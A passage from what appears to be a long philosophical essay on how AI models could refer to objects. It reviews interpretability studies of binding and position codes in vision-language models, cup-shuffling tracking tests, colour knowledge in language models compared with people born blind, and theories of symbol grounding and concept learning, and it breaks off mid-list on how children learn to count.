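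The search grew out of the binding problem, which is how to keep track of which features belong to the same item. Suppose a network has one internal state each for red, blue, square and circle. A picture of a red square and a blue circle activates all four, but so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The network can't distinguish the two pictures unless it also represents which color goes with which shape. It could have a separate state for every combination, but that would take a huge number of states, and nothing it learned about red squares would carry over to red circles.

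Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reuses its features. Its states for two coloured shapes were more alike if the shapes shared a colour or form. The pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable features, and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate states for each combination. A model that reuses features needs some way to bind them together.

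### Binding indexes in text models

A language model faces the same problem when it processes "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" and has to identify who loves pie. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found vectors in language models that tie such words together. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) explain in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that the model adds these vectors, called binding indexes, to its states for the words, and that researchers can make it mix up the pairs by changing the indexes. The indexes don't depend on which words they tie together, so they seem to mark an item without describing it.

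Later researchers concluded that models use order. On this account, the model works out that "pie" is in the second pair, then looks up the name in that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this is only part of the explanation. They used activation patching, which involves running a model on two inputs, copying an internal state from the second run into the first, and seeing how the answer changes. If the answer changes as it would if the copied state carried a certain kind of information, the state probably carries that information.

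In one of their examples, the first text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. The second text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is about Ann. After the researchers copy a state from the second run into the first, the model might answer:

- "jam", if the state records that the answer is in the second pair
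- "ale", if the state records that the question is about Ann, who has ale in the first text
- "pie", if the state points directly to the word "pie"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models. In one model, given a text with 20 groups of words, order controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Only the use of order resembles picking out an item without describing it. A model that finds the answer through "Ann" is using something the text says about the item, much as a description does.

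Training can change which mechanism a network uses. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small network to answer questions about lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It relied almost entirely on the order of the items, and its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, where order didn't help. The network began to match items by content and kept doing so when it was given text again, and its accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%.

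### Position codes in a vision-language model

Assouel and colleagues looked for indexes in Qwen2-VL-7B. In this kind of model, a network called a vision encoder divides the image into small patches and passes a vector for each patch to a language model. The researchers showed the model six coloured shapes with a caption describing five of them, so it had to find and describe the sixth. Then they examined the states from which the model predicts its next word. Around layers 19 and 20, these states grouped by the position of the undescribed object, and from about layer 23 they grouped by its colour and shape. The model seemed to compute the object's position first and then use it to look up the features.

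To test this, Assouel and colleagues patched individual attention heads, the units within a layer that move information from one token to another. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption begins "This is an image with a red square and a". The next word should be "blue". In the second image, the two objects have swapped places. The blue circle is still the object to describe next, but it is now on the left.

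When the researchers copy a head's output into the first run, the answer should stay "blue" if the head carries the colour, because "blue" is the answer in both runs. If the head carries the position, the answer should shift towards "red", because the copied position is on the left, where the first image has red. The heads that pushed the answer towards red were mainly in layers 18 to 21.

For the second test, suppose the other image keeps the red square in place but replaces the blue circle with a green triangle. The position is the same in both images, so only a head that carries the features should push the answer towards green. These heads were mainly in layers 21 to 27.

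Assouel and colleagues also changed the position codes themselves. They showed the model four objects in a square grid and asked for the colour of one of the shapes. Each token has a key, a vector that helps determine how much attention other tokens give it. The researchers averaged the difference between the keys at two places over many images, then added it to the keys of the object in one place and subtracted it from those of the object in the other. Doing this in layers 21 to 28 made the model report the other object's colour, with an efficacy of 93% to 99% depending on the pair of places. It was much less effective in earlier layers. The same average difference worked whatever the colours and shapes were, so the code doesn't seem to depend on what the object is like.

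These results are good evidence that one model uses position to select objects in simple drawings. But if someone asks for the colour of the circle, the model first has to find the circle. Assouel and colleagues found signs of an earlier stage, around layers 5 to 15, in which the model uses the features named in the text to work out where an object is. The model therefore goes from a description to a position and then to further features, whereas a visual index is supposed to come before any description.

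### Binding errors

Vision-language models often assign features to the wrong objects, especially when objects share features. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes artificial vision models as markedly worse at binding than the brain. In tests by Assouel and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly described the missing object in a grid of 16 79% of the time when the objects varied widely, but only 59% of the time when they were combinations of four colours and four shapes. Its position codes were also weaker with these combinations. When the researchers replaced the model's state at layer 18 with the average state from the easier images in which the missing object was in the same place, accuracy on the harder images rose to 70%, so weak position codes seem to cause about half of the extra errors.

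Haputhanthri and colleagues traced errors to interference between similar objects. When a model searched for a green T, for example, its attention went mainly to other objects that were green or were Ts. Training models to write down the coordinates of objects one at a time eliminated the errors. In Molmo-7B, which already had such training, attention also moved from object to object, although nobody had trained the model where to attend.

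When Haputhanthri and colleagues made Molmo attend again to an object it had already counted, it carried on with the objects it hadn't yet counted instead of starting again from there. It apparently keeps some record of which objects it has counted, as a person might when counting with visual indexes. But the record may be a list of places.

### A code for places

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) revised this account after studying five models. They found that most of the position information comes from the vision encoder and is in the background as well as the objects. When they exchanged only the patches that contained two squares, the answer did not reliably change, but it changed when they exchanged the whole strips of image around the squares. When they removed the encoder's position information, the language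 model produced a weaker position code of its own, on the objects.

These experiments suggest that the main code is more like grid references printed on a map than a label attached to an object. They don't directly contradict the experiments of Assouel and colleagues, who changed the keys and asked a different question.

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models attach position codes to the words for objects in the user's question. They could largely predict these codes from the models' positional encodings, the numbers that represent where each image patch lies. Changing the codes reversed nearly two-thirds of the typical model's answers about left and right, while random changes of the same size reversed about 30%.

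These codes stay with the place when the object moves, whereas a visual index follows the object. The first patching test depended on this, because the blue circle had to take on the code for the left side when it was on the left. Kang and colleagues could not have found such an index with their method, because they isolated the position codes by subtracting everything in an object's state that stayed the same wherever the object was. The codes they found are closer to the description "the thing on the left" than to "this". They fit Campbell's view, which starts from attention to a place, better than Pylyshyn's.

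### Following a moving object

A model might still have another kind of index that follows objects, and only moving images can reveal one. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested models on short computer-generated videos. In half of them, a ball goes under one of three identical cups, which then change places five times. In the other half, a playing card turns face down before the shuffling starts. No single frame shows where the target ends up, so a model has to follow it.

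Every existing model Liu and Lee tested scored close to one in three, the result of guessing. Most had no difficulty when the cups stayed still, but did much worse after a single swap. On real recordings of cup games, Gemini-3-Pro scored 80%, but this fell to 31% when they kept only shuffled games with three cups and no visual shortcuts, such as transparent cups or cups that looked different from one another. The model had apparently been recognising cups by their appearance instead of following them.

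The newest closed models do far better. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 94% of the computer-generated cup games and 96% of the card games correctly, and that GPT-6.1 answered all of both correctly. On real cup games without shortcuts, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. Open models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on the computer-generated games. GPT-6.1 did almost as well on mirror images of the real videos and solved all 56 unpublished card games that the researchers had made, so its answers were probably not memorized.

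Some current models can therefore follow one object among identical ones, even a card whose face is no longer visible. This doesn't show that they use an index. A model could write "the ball is under the left cup" and update that description after every swap. Liu and Lee used a similar method to raise one model's score to 91%, training it to answer from a written list of the target's coordinates at half-second intervals. They also proved that, given a widely accepted conjecture, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can't track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos without such intermediate steps. The proof doesn't cover short games with three cups.

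GPT-6.1 used an average of 125 tokens of reasoning for each real cup game, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5. That is too few to write out a long list of coordinates, but enough to describe a few swaps. Pylyshyn and Storm could rule out one step-by-step strategy in people because the crosses in their experiment moved too fast for it. The cup games don't rule out such a strategy for GPT-6.1. They also don't test whether it can follow an object that changes colour or shape, as people can. To find out whether GPT-6.1 has something like a visual index, researchers would have to examine its internal states while it follows a cup.

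Yang and colleagues also built a system with an index. A separate tracking program gives each cup a number and keeps the number on the cup as it moves. The vision-language model only has to identify which numbered cup the ball is under just after the ball disappears, then answer from a written record of where that number ended up. With this system, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 28% to 100% on both computer-generated games. When the model was also shown the video again before answering, its score on the cup game fell to 38%, although the record was still correct.

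The numbers serve as visual indexes, since they don't describe what a cup looks like. But the system uses a description before it has these indexes. The vision-language model first reads the question, identifies cups as the relevant objects and draws boxes around them for the program to follow.

### From a patch to a thing

Even an index that followed its object perfectly might refer only to part of the input. The squares and circles in Assouel and colleagues' images exist only in those images, so the experiment couldn't show that the position code refers to anything outside them. Similarly, "Ann" and "pie" can share a binding index in a text even though neither the person nor the pie exists.

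A photograph of a mug does have a cause in the world, but the distality problem returns, because the code might refer to the mug or only to the image patches. For human vision, the best reply was that people keep track of things that are briefly out of sight. That reply is weaker for models that receive all the frames of a video together, because the frames that show the ball remain in the input after it has gone under the cup, and the model's state could refer to patches in those frames. An agent that receives images one at a time and doesn't keep the old ones would be a better test.

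In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how links between words and an environment develop during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which included transcribers' notes on what was happening. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for speech and one for the notes, so the network had to learn any connection between "book" in the note "takes book from mother" and "book" in the spoken phrase "a book in it".

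The network learned to connect notes with the spoken words that followed them. It gave the spoken word "book" a higher probability after a note that mentioned a book than after one that mentioned a toy, and how often the two tokens had appeared together didn't fully explain the difference. The connection depended mostly on attention heads in the middle layers, around layers 7 and 8 of 12, which carried information from the note to the point where the network predicted the spoken word. Switching off these heads raised the average surprisal of the right word, which is higher when the network gives the word a lower probability, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference.

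But the "environment" in this experiment consisted of words. A transcriber had already decided that the thing in the child's hands was a book, so the network only had to match one set of human labels with another or, in Harnad's terms, translate between two dictionaries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the experiment can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols connect with one another.

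Their second version replaced the notes with photographs, which a vision encoder called DINOv2 turned into patches. DINOv2 learns from images without any text, so nobody had labelled what the network received. Heads of the same kind appeared, though the effect was smaller. The researchers identified these heads using boxes that people had drawn around the objects, but they didn't use the boxes in training. People's concepts entered the training through the dialogue, because the network learned to predict "book" from people who had looked at a picture and called something in it a book. The word is therefore causally connected to books through the photographs as well as through its speakers, but the speakers still decided which things to call books.

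### Whether captions supply the concepts

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that neural networks can learn where one object ends and the next begins without captions. They trained a probe to judge from the vectors for two image patches whether the patches belonged to the same object. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. The probe was right 90.2% of the time with a version of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and 82.9% of the time with CLIP, which learns from images with captions. It was right only 76.3% of the time with MAE, which also learns without captions, by filling in missing parts of images.

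Captions therefore aren't necessary for a network to group patches into objects, though training on images alone isn't always enough. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns to group patches because its training rewards consistent results for different views of the same image. People had outlined the objects used to train the probe, but the network also used the signal the probe found. When Li and colleagues removed that signal, the network got worse at its original training task.

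Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, shows that the signal falls well short of an index. It weakens as the distance between two patches grows, so a probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs within the smallest objects but only 61.6% within the largest. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two dogs, than at separating objects of different classes. An index has to distinguish two dogs however similar they are, but part of this signal seems to depend on the kind of object a patch belongs to.

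Singal also found that the probe joined a part to its whole, such as a handle to its mug, as readily as two patches of the whole. Applied to the network, Quine's question is whether it singles out mugs or undetached mug parts. The result doesn't settle this, because the probe was trained on outlines in which people had marked the whole mug as one object. A probe trained on outlines of handles might find handles in the same vectors.

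## Can text supply what acquaintance would?

Colour words are a good test of whether understanding requires acquaintance or only relations among internal states, because only sight detects colour. If relations are enough, a system could understand "red" by knowing how red relates to orange, green, blood and fire, even if it had never detected a colour. On Russell's principle, such a system would still lack the acquaintance that understanding requires. The relational view depends on text containing enough information to work out how colours relate to one another, which researchers can check. The acquaintance view is harder to test because it leaves open whether a lack of acquaintance would change the system's answers.

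### How models arrange colours

Researchers often represent colours as points in a space called CIELAB. A point's coordinates record how light the colour is, where it falls between red and green, and where it falls between blue and yellow. The distance between two points reflects how different the colours look. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with the vectors for 18 common colour words in three early language models trained only on text.

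For each pair of words, the researchers compared the similarity of the vectors with the similarity of the colours. The agreement was better than chance but weak, with a correlation of at most 0.26 for one of the models, BERT. They also fitted a linear formula that predicted a colour's coordinates from the vectors for the words people had used to name it. This formula explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than it did when they shuffled the colours. This test is easier to pass, because the researchers fit the formula to known pairs of words and colours, and it can stretch and rotate the model's space to match them. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word did almost as well. Text clearly contains information about colour, but these early models' arrangement of colours was not much like people's.

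In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the differences between 93 colours, two at a time, and compared the results with ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for GPT-3.5. Since two sets of ratings can correlate well while agreeing only on broad groups of colours, they added a stricter test. They removed the labels and used an algorithm to look for the pairing of colours that made corresponding distances in the two sets as nearly equal as possible. It paired 91.4% of the colours correctly for GPT-4 and 11.8% for GPT-3.5, compared with about 1% by chance. Distances in CIELAB, a standard colour space, had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings, but the algorithm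 paired only 4.3% of the colours correctly when it used them.

GPT-4's result isn't clean evidence of what a model can learn from text alone, because GPT-4 may have learned from images too. The prompts also identified each colour by a hex code, which specifies how much red, green and blue light to mix. But GPT-4 can't simply have compared those amounts, since distances calculated from them produced only 5.4% correct pairings.

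In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) report that colour terms elicited from language models divide up the range of colours about as efficiently as human vocabularies do, but still conclude that text supplies only the relations among words and that the senses supply the perceptual content.

### What matching similarities leave open

Suppose there are only four colours, and we place red, yellow, green and blue in that order at the corners of a square. Each colour is one step from its two neighbours and two steps from the colour opposite. If we exchange red and green, each is still one step from yellow and blue, and opposite colours are still two steps apart. All six distances are the same as before, so comparing them could not detect the exchange. Moving every colour to the next corner also preserves the distances. In all, eight arrangements, including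 the original, have the same distances, and an algorithm that had only the distances could not determine which was correct.

Real colours are less regular. GPT-4's high score suggests that, with 93 colours, only one pairing fits the human ratings well. But a version of Newman's objection applies even to a unique pairing. The distances between a model's states can match the distances between people's colour experiences without the states having anything else in common with those experiences. Similarly, a map and its mirror image show the same distance between any two towns, however irregularly the towns are spread out.

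The same doubt arises about people. *Perceptual Categories Derived from Reid's "Common Sense" Philosophy* points out that everyone with normal colour vision puts lights of different wavelengths in the same order, but that this doesn't show they have the same experiences. One person's experience of short wavelengths might be like another's experience of long ones.

Relations between colour words and other words can rule out some of these exchanges. If a model connects "red" with blood and "green" with grass, exchanging the two colours breaks some of those relations. This helps to explain how "red" could refer to red, provided that "blood" and "grass" already refer to something. The relations don't rule out an exchange of colour experiences, because a person who saw red as others see green would also call blood red.

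### Ratings of the senses and of movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 English words. The ratings covered general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, and how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses or through actions with five parts of the body. Xu and colleagues classed GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM as text-only models, and GPT-4 and Gemini as models also trained on images.

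For most general features, the correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings was above 0.5, and it reached 0.90 for pleasantness even with GPT-3.5. Correlations for the senses and for movement were significantly weaker. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Those six sensory and motor comparisons all involved GPT-4.

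The final analysis compared how each person's and each model's ratings arranged the words relative to one another. For the two GPT models, the average correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The evidence for a shortfall is therefore stronger for movement than for the senses.

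GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26%. Images may have given the newer models something like acquaintance, but they could also have helped by carrying information that text leaves out. The models differed in other ways too, many of which their developers haven't disclosed, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. They also offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. One is that people may seldom describe their movements. The other, which does involve acquaintance, is that knowledge of movement may depend on having a body.

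When Xu and colleagues asked the models how strongly they experienced something, the models replied that they had no bodies. The researchers therefore asked how strongly "human beings" experience it, which is information that someone without the experience might learn from other people.

The same gap appears in some newer models. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,572 words and found that its arrangement of the words correlated with people's at only 0.192. Further training on people's ratings of 2,358 other words raised the correlation to 0.724. Training the model instead on Dutch ratings of the six senses raised the correlation for English words to 0.577. It also improved the model's ratings of movement, although the Dutch data contained no movement ratings.

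The model received no images or bodily experience during this further training, only numbers from 0 to 5 written by people who had senses and bodies. This is good evidence that most of the original gap came from missing information or from difficulty using information the model already had. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the model's ratings for sight before this training had a slightly negative correlation with people's, even though a model that can describe a rainbow presumably has the information that people see rainbows. Training on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped much less, which also suggests that part of what the model learned was how to do the rating task.

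*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, this time with 21 language models, and found a large and consistent gap between the models and people. Yet a search of Google's Gemma models found some internal features related to the kinds of experience that ground such concepts for people. Models may therefore have information about experience without using it as people do.

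### What people born blind know about colour

Even young children who were born blind understand that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. John Locke thought that a blind person could never understand colour, according to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). He was wrong to suggest that such a person might learn to call marigolds yellow but think that "yellow" referred to their texture.

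People born blind also know a good deal about how colours relate to one another. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. But their knowledge isn't identical to sighted people's. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people matched colour names to musical tones. Blind people's choices resembled sighted people's, except that they didn't distinguish red from green, so swapping those two colours would have made little difference to their answers on that task.

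People can learn about colour from speech through indirect associations. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, analysed how 12 people born blind and a larger sighted group placed nine colour words on scales such as cold to hot. The two groups' answers were very similar, and word vectors trained on fiction partly predicted both. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "blue" and "cold", made almost no difference to the predictions. Removing sentences with words that link the two, such as "ice", weakened the predictions considerably. This removed 31% of the training text, but the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result, since another cut removed 80% and weakened the predictions less.

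Blind and sighted people differ most in what they know about the colours of particular things. Kim, Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Yet sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Instead, they seemed to infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

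Inference works better when there is a reason for a thing's colour. Blind and sighted people agree that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, as Hauptman, Keil and colleagues explain in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. The researchers asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected more colours in a book of fairy tales than in an instruction manual, and blind people explained that colours attract children's attention. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's answers. Answers from what the researchers describe as a text-only version of GPT-4 had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people.

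Large models can do better than blind people at naming the colours of particular objects. Only half of the blind participants in an earlier study said that bananas were yellow and polar bears white, whereas GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. GPT-4 has had access to far more text, and it would be strange to conclude that it understands "pink" better than a blind adult does. A blind person could learn an axolotl's colour by being told, so not knowing it is a lack of information, even if the person also lacks acquaintance with pink.

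Knowing an object's colour is also different from using that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to group them. This could be because they have never seen colours, or because colour is of little practical use to them.

The evidence from blind people shows that someone can learn many relations among colours without seeing any. It doesn't show that acquaintance is unnecessary in general, because people born blind are acquainted with sounds, textures, warmth and their own feelings. They may understand what colour is partly by comparing it with these. A text-only model has none of these experiences to draw on, though it might have some other kind.

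### Separating missing information from missing acquaintance

When researchers add images to a model's training, they add both information and contact with what the images show. An experiment could vary the two separately. Researchers could remove every statement about the colours of certain animals from a body of text and then train four versions of the same network:

- one on the remaining text alone
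- one on that text and written statements of the animals' colours
- one on that text and photographs in which the animals' colours have been changed at random
- one on that text and ordinary photographs

The network trained on altered photographs would be exposed to colours but would get no information about which animals have them. All four networks would then answer questions in words. Some questions would be about an animal's colour, and others would require the network to use colour without being told to, for example when grouping the animals.

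If written statements helped as much as ordinary photographs, and altered photographs didn't help, missing information would explain the shortfall. The researchers could also train a fifth version of the network with both written statements and altered photographs. If instead this version used colour much better than the one with written statements alone, contact with colours would seem to contribute something that the statements didn't. But the altered photographs would still carry information about how colours vary and blend, so the researchers would have to include that in the written statements too. Wu, Conde and colleagues found results suggesting that written information would close much of the gap, but they didn't compare it with training on images.

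Even a perfect version of this experiment would test only one kind of acquaintance, a causal link that carries information. Russell meant direct awareness, and a photograph might give a network the causal link without making it aware of anything. If the network with written statements answered every question as well as a sighted person, a follower of Russell could still say it didn't understand "red". If it did badly, an opponent could reply that it had failed to use its information. A test of abilities can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether understanding requires awareness as well as abilities.

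Behaviour is better evidence of whether a model meets the looser requirements. Gareth Evans, for instance, requires that thinkers can distinguish what they are thinking about from everything else. A model that could not tell red from green by any means, including description, would fail that requirement whether or not it was conscious.

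## What may be built in before it counts as a concept

Every system starts with something built in. A baby's visual system joins neighbouring edges before the baby knows what anything is, and a language model begins training with layers, a vocabulary of tokens and a rule for adjusting its weights. Whether a state can come to refer to dogs without concepts supplied in advance depends partly on which of these count as concepts. Taddeo and Floridi set the strictest standard for what may be built in, and tried to meet it themselves.

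### Eight proposals and their hidden help

Taddeo and Floridi applied their zero semantic commitment condition to eight proposals from the fifteen years after Harnad's paper. All eight try to ground an artificial agent's symbols in what the agent senses and does. Taddeo and Floridi argue that each agent depends at some stage on semantic resources it did not develop itself.

Harnad's own proposal, the design behind the imaginary robot PERC, combines neural networks with a symbol system, in three stages:

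1. The agent turns its sensory input into internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors.
2. Neural networks compare the copies and find the features that all horses, for example, have in common.
3. The agent gives a name to whatever has those features, and the symbol system combines names into new ones. An agent with grounded names for horses and stripes could then understand "zebra" as a striped horse.

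Taddeo and Floridi object to stage 2 because the agent needs a collection of horses to find what horses have in common, and it can't yet tell what a horse is. The agent wouldn't need common features if one horse could stand for all the others, as the philosopher George Berkeley thought happened with human ideas. But something would still have to group the horses, choose the one that represents them, and make it represent them as four-legged things rather than white things. This is the qua problem again, and whoever selects the training pictures solves it for the agent.

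A second example is Kismet, a robotic head built at MIT with colour cameras and a microphone. Its trainer shows it a green object while saying "green", then hides the object and brings it back only if Kismet makes a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi argue that the trainer has already connected the word with the object, so the lesson differs little from loading a table of words and meanings. They also think Kismet would fail to apply the word to other green things, treating "green" as a name for one object, as someone might call a black dog "Blackie". Even a robot that applied the word correctly would still have learned it from someone who knew what it meant.

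Taddeo and Floridi treat rewards as outside help too. Ron Sun's program CLARION learned by trial and error which actions led to its goals, but a programmer had decided the goals and what counted as success. Sun suggested that evolution might supply these without a programmer. Taddeo and Floridi replied that in simulated evolution a programmer still chooses the formula that determines which agents survive.

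### A robot that names its own actions

Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a solution of their own. They describe a robot called FOTOC, which contains two machines. One moves around a laboratory, and the other produces symbols. Grounding takes four steps:

1. The first machine performs an action, such as turning left, which puts it into a certain internal state. Similar actions produce the same state.
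2. The second machine reads this state less finely. A left turn of 32 degrees may register only as a left turn.
3. The second machine takes an unused symbol, pairs it with the state and stores the pair.
4. When a similar state occurs again, the second machine produces the same symbol.

If e is an interaction with the environment, f(e) is the resulting internal state and g(f(e)) is the symbol. The symbol's meaning is the internal state, which connects the symbol to a type of action. Taddeo and Floridi stress that the action's purpose does not affect this meaning. The symbol means the same whether the robot, FOTOC, turns left to avoid a wall or for no reason. Since the internal states follow mechanically from the robot's movements, Taddeo and Floridi conclude that nobody has put any meaning into the robot.

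The robot still has to learn to keep its pairings stable. Taddeo and Floridi suggest it could do this by Hebb's rule, under which connections grow stronger when the things they connect are active together. In a simulated population, evolution could favour robots that follow this rule. The robots could then come to share symbols. If one robot produces its symbol for hiding when a predator is near, the robots that respond by hiding survive and learn to use the symbol too.

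The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka argues that this solution also breaks the zero semantic commitment condition. She adds that the relation between symbols and internal states is too loose, and that the symbols are useless to the robot because they can't misrepresent anything. Taddeo and Floridi say that an action gives a symbol its meaning even if the robot performs it incorrectly. A visual index can't misrepresent its object either, but the visual system uses it in representations that can be wrong. FOTOC does nothing comparable with its symbols, at least until it starts to communicate.

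Müller presents the difficulty as a dilemma. A symbol can be used rightly or wrongly only if the system can succeed or fail, which requires goals. If FOTOC has goals, Taddeo and Floridi have allowed it the goals they refused to allow CLARION. If it has none, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which nobody thinks is meaningful.

The appeal to evolution is open to the objection they made against Sun. They suppose that some parts of the simulated environment give more energy to robots that follow Hebb's rule, and say the robots merely adapt to this bias. But a programmer has to write the bias into the simulation. The defence works better for animals, since nobody designed the environments in which they evolved.

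### Whether a child could meet the condition

An individual child would not meet the requirement that no concepts be supplied in advance. Carey (2014) argues in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* that infants have innate concepts of objects, agents, goals and causes. Even if these are only perceptual abilities, as Goodman suggests for objects, children still learn "green" from people who already know what it means, just as Kismet did. Taddeo and Floridi accept that people have an innate predisposition for language and a community of speakers to learn from, but say that we can't assume either for an artificial agent. This restriction is fair if the aim is to explain how meaning begins.

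We might instead apply the condition to a whole species. At some point, creatures whose states meant nothing had descendants whose states meant something, without a teacher. Müller thinks explaining how this happened is a real problem, but that the condition seems to rule out any answer, because species develop by passing on innate resources. Müller may be reading the condition too strictly. An account of evolution could explain each inherited resource by a simpler one until it reached resources with no meaning. People would then meet the condition as a species, but a language model would not, because its history includes the people who built it and wrote its training text.

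Müller also argues that plants and single-celled organisms have goals although nothing in them has meaning. If he is right, a designer can give a machine a goal without giving its internal states meaning, and Taddeo and Floridi were wrong to treat every built-in standard of success as a semantic resource.

### Fodor's puzzle about learning

Jerry Fodor raised a puzzle that threatens a more modest claim, that a learner who has some concepts can acquire others. Carey, drawing on the philosopher Georges Rey, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

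1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only with concepts it already has, or with combinations of them.
3. Most concepts that we express with a single simple word, such as the concept of a dog, are not combinations of simpler ones.
4. So a learner who tests the hypothesis that a word applies to dogs must already have the concept of a dog.
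5. So nobody can learn such a concept, and it must be innate.

Suppose someone has to work out from examples which playing cards a made-up word applies to. They might guess "red cards", and then "red cards below six", using concepts they had before the game began. But if a new word means "dog", the correct guess is that it applies to dogs, and a learner who can make that guess already has the concept and learns only the word. By this argument, the concepts of a kangaroo and a quark are innate too. Fodor later argued that people can't learn even concepts that have simpler parts.

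Carey rejects the first two premises. Indigo buntings, birds that migrate at night, learn as nestlings which way is north by registering the point around which the stars turn. Steven Emlen raised some in a planetarium where the sky turned around a different point, and they later set their course by that point. The birds have a mechanism that computes where north is. They don't choose among several hypotheses about it or build their representation of north out of simpler ones.

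The buntings' representation of north is probably not a concept, since they use it only to navigate. But Carey thinks people have a similar mechanism for kinds of objects. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time stores what it looks like and forms a concept of anything of the same kind. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, also hold that people can learn new basic concepts in more than one way.

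This mechanism addresses part of the qua problem. Rey asked why the new concept should be of kangaroos and not of animals, one particular kangaroo or undetached kangaroo parts. Carey answers that the mechanism produces only concepts at an intermediate level of generality, such as dog or kangaroo, and says psychologists discovered this by experiment. The mechanism could therefore select dogs over mammals, which object tracking can't do. However, Carey says it relies on an innate, abstract concept of a kind of object. The learner needs that general concept in advance, though not the concept of a kangaroo, so the mechanism answers Fodor but doesn't satisfy Taddeo and Floridi.

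### Learning to count

Carey's best-known reply to Fodor concerns harder cases, in which a learner has no existing place for the new concept. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) calls the process of learning such a concept Quinian bootstrapping. The learner first acquires a set of symbols that are related to one another but mean little or nothing, then gives them meaning.

Middle-class American children can recite the first few number words soon after they turn two, but they take another year and a half to two years to learn what counting is for. At first they understand only "one". About seven to nine months later they understand "two", and then "three" and "four". A child at the "two" stage can recite the list past five but can't hand over five things on request.

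According to Carey, children begin with three relevant abilities. They can keep track of up to three or four individual things, estimate larger quantities roughly, and understand words such as "a" and "some". None of these can represent exactly seven. Children get from there to counting in four steps:

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as a list, which at first means no more than "a, b, c, d, e".
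2. The child separately connects "one" with a stored model of a single thing, "two" with a model of two things, and so on up to "three" or "four". A word applies to any group whose members pair off exactly with the things in its model.
3. The child notices that counting a group of three ends on the same word that the child already uses for groups of three.
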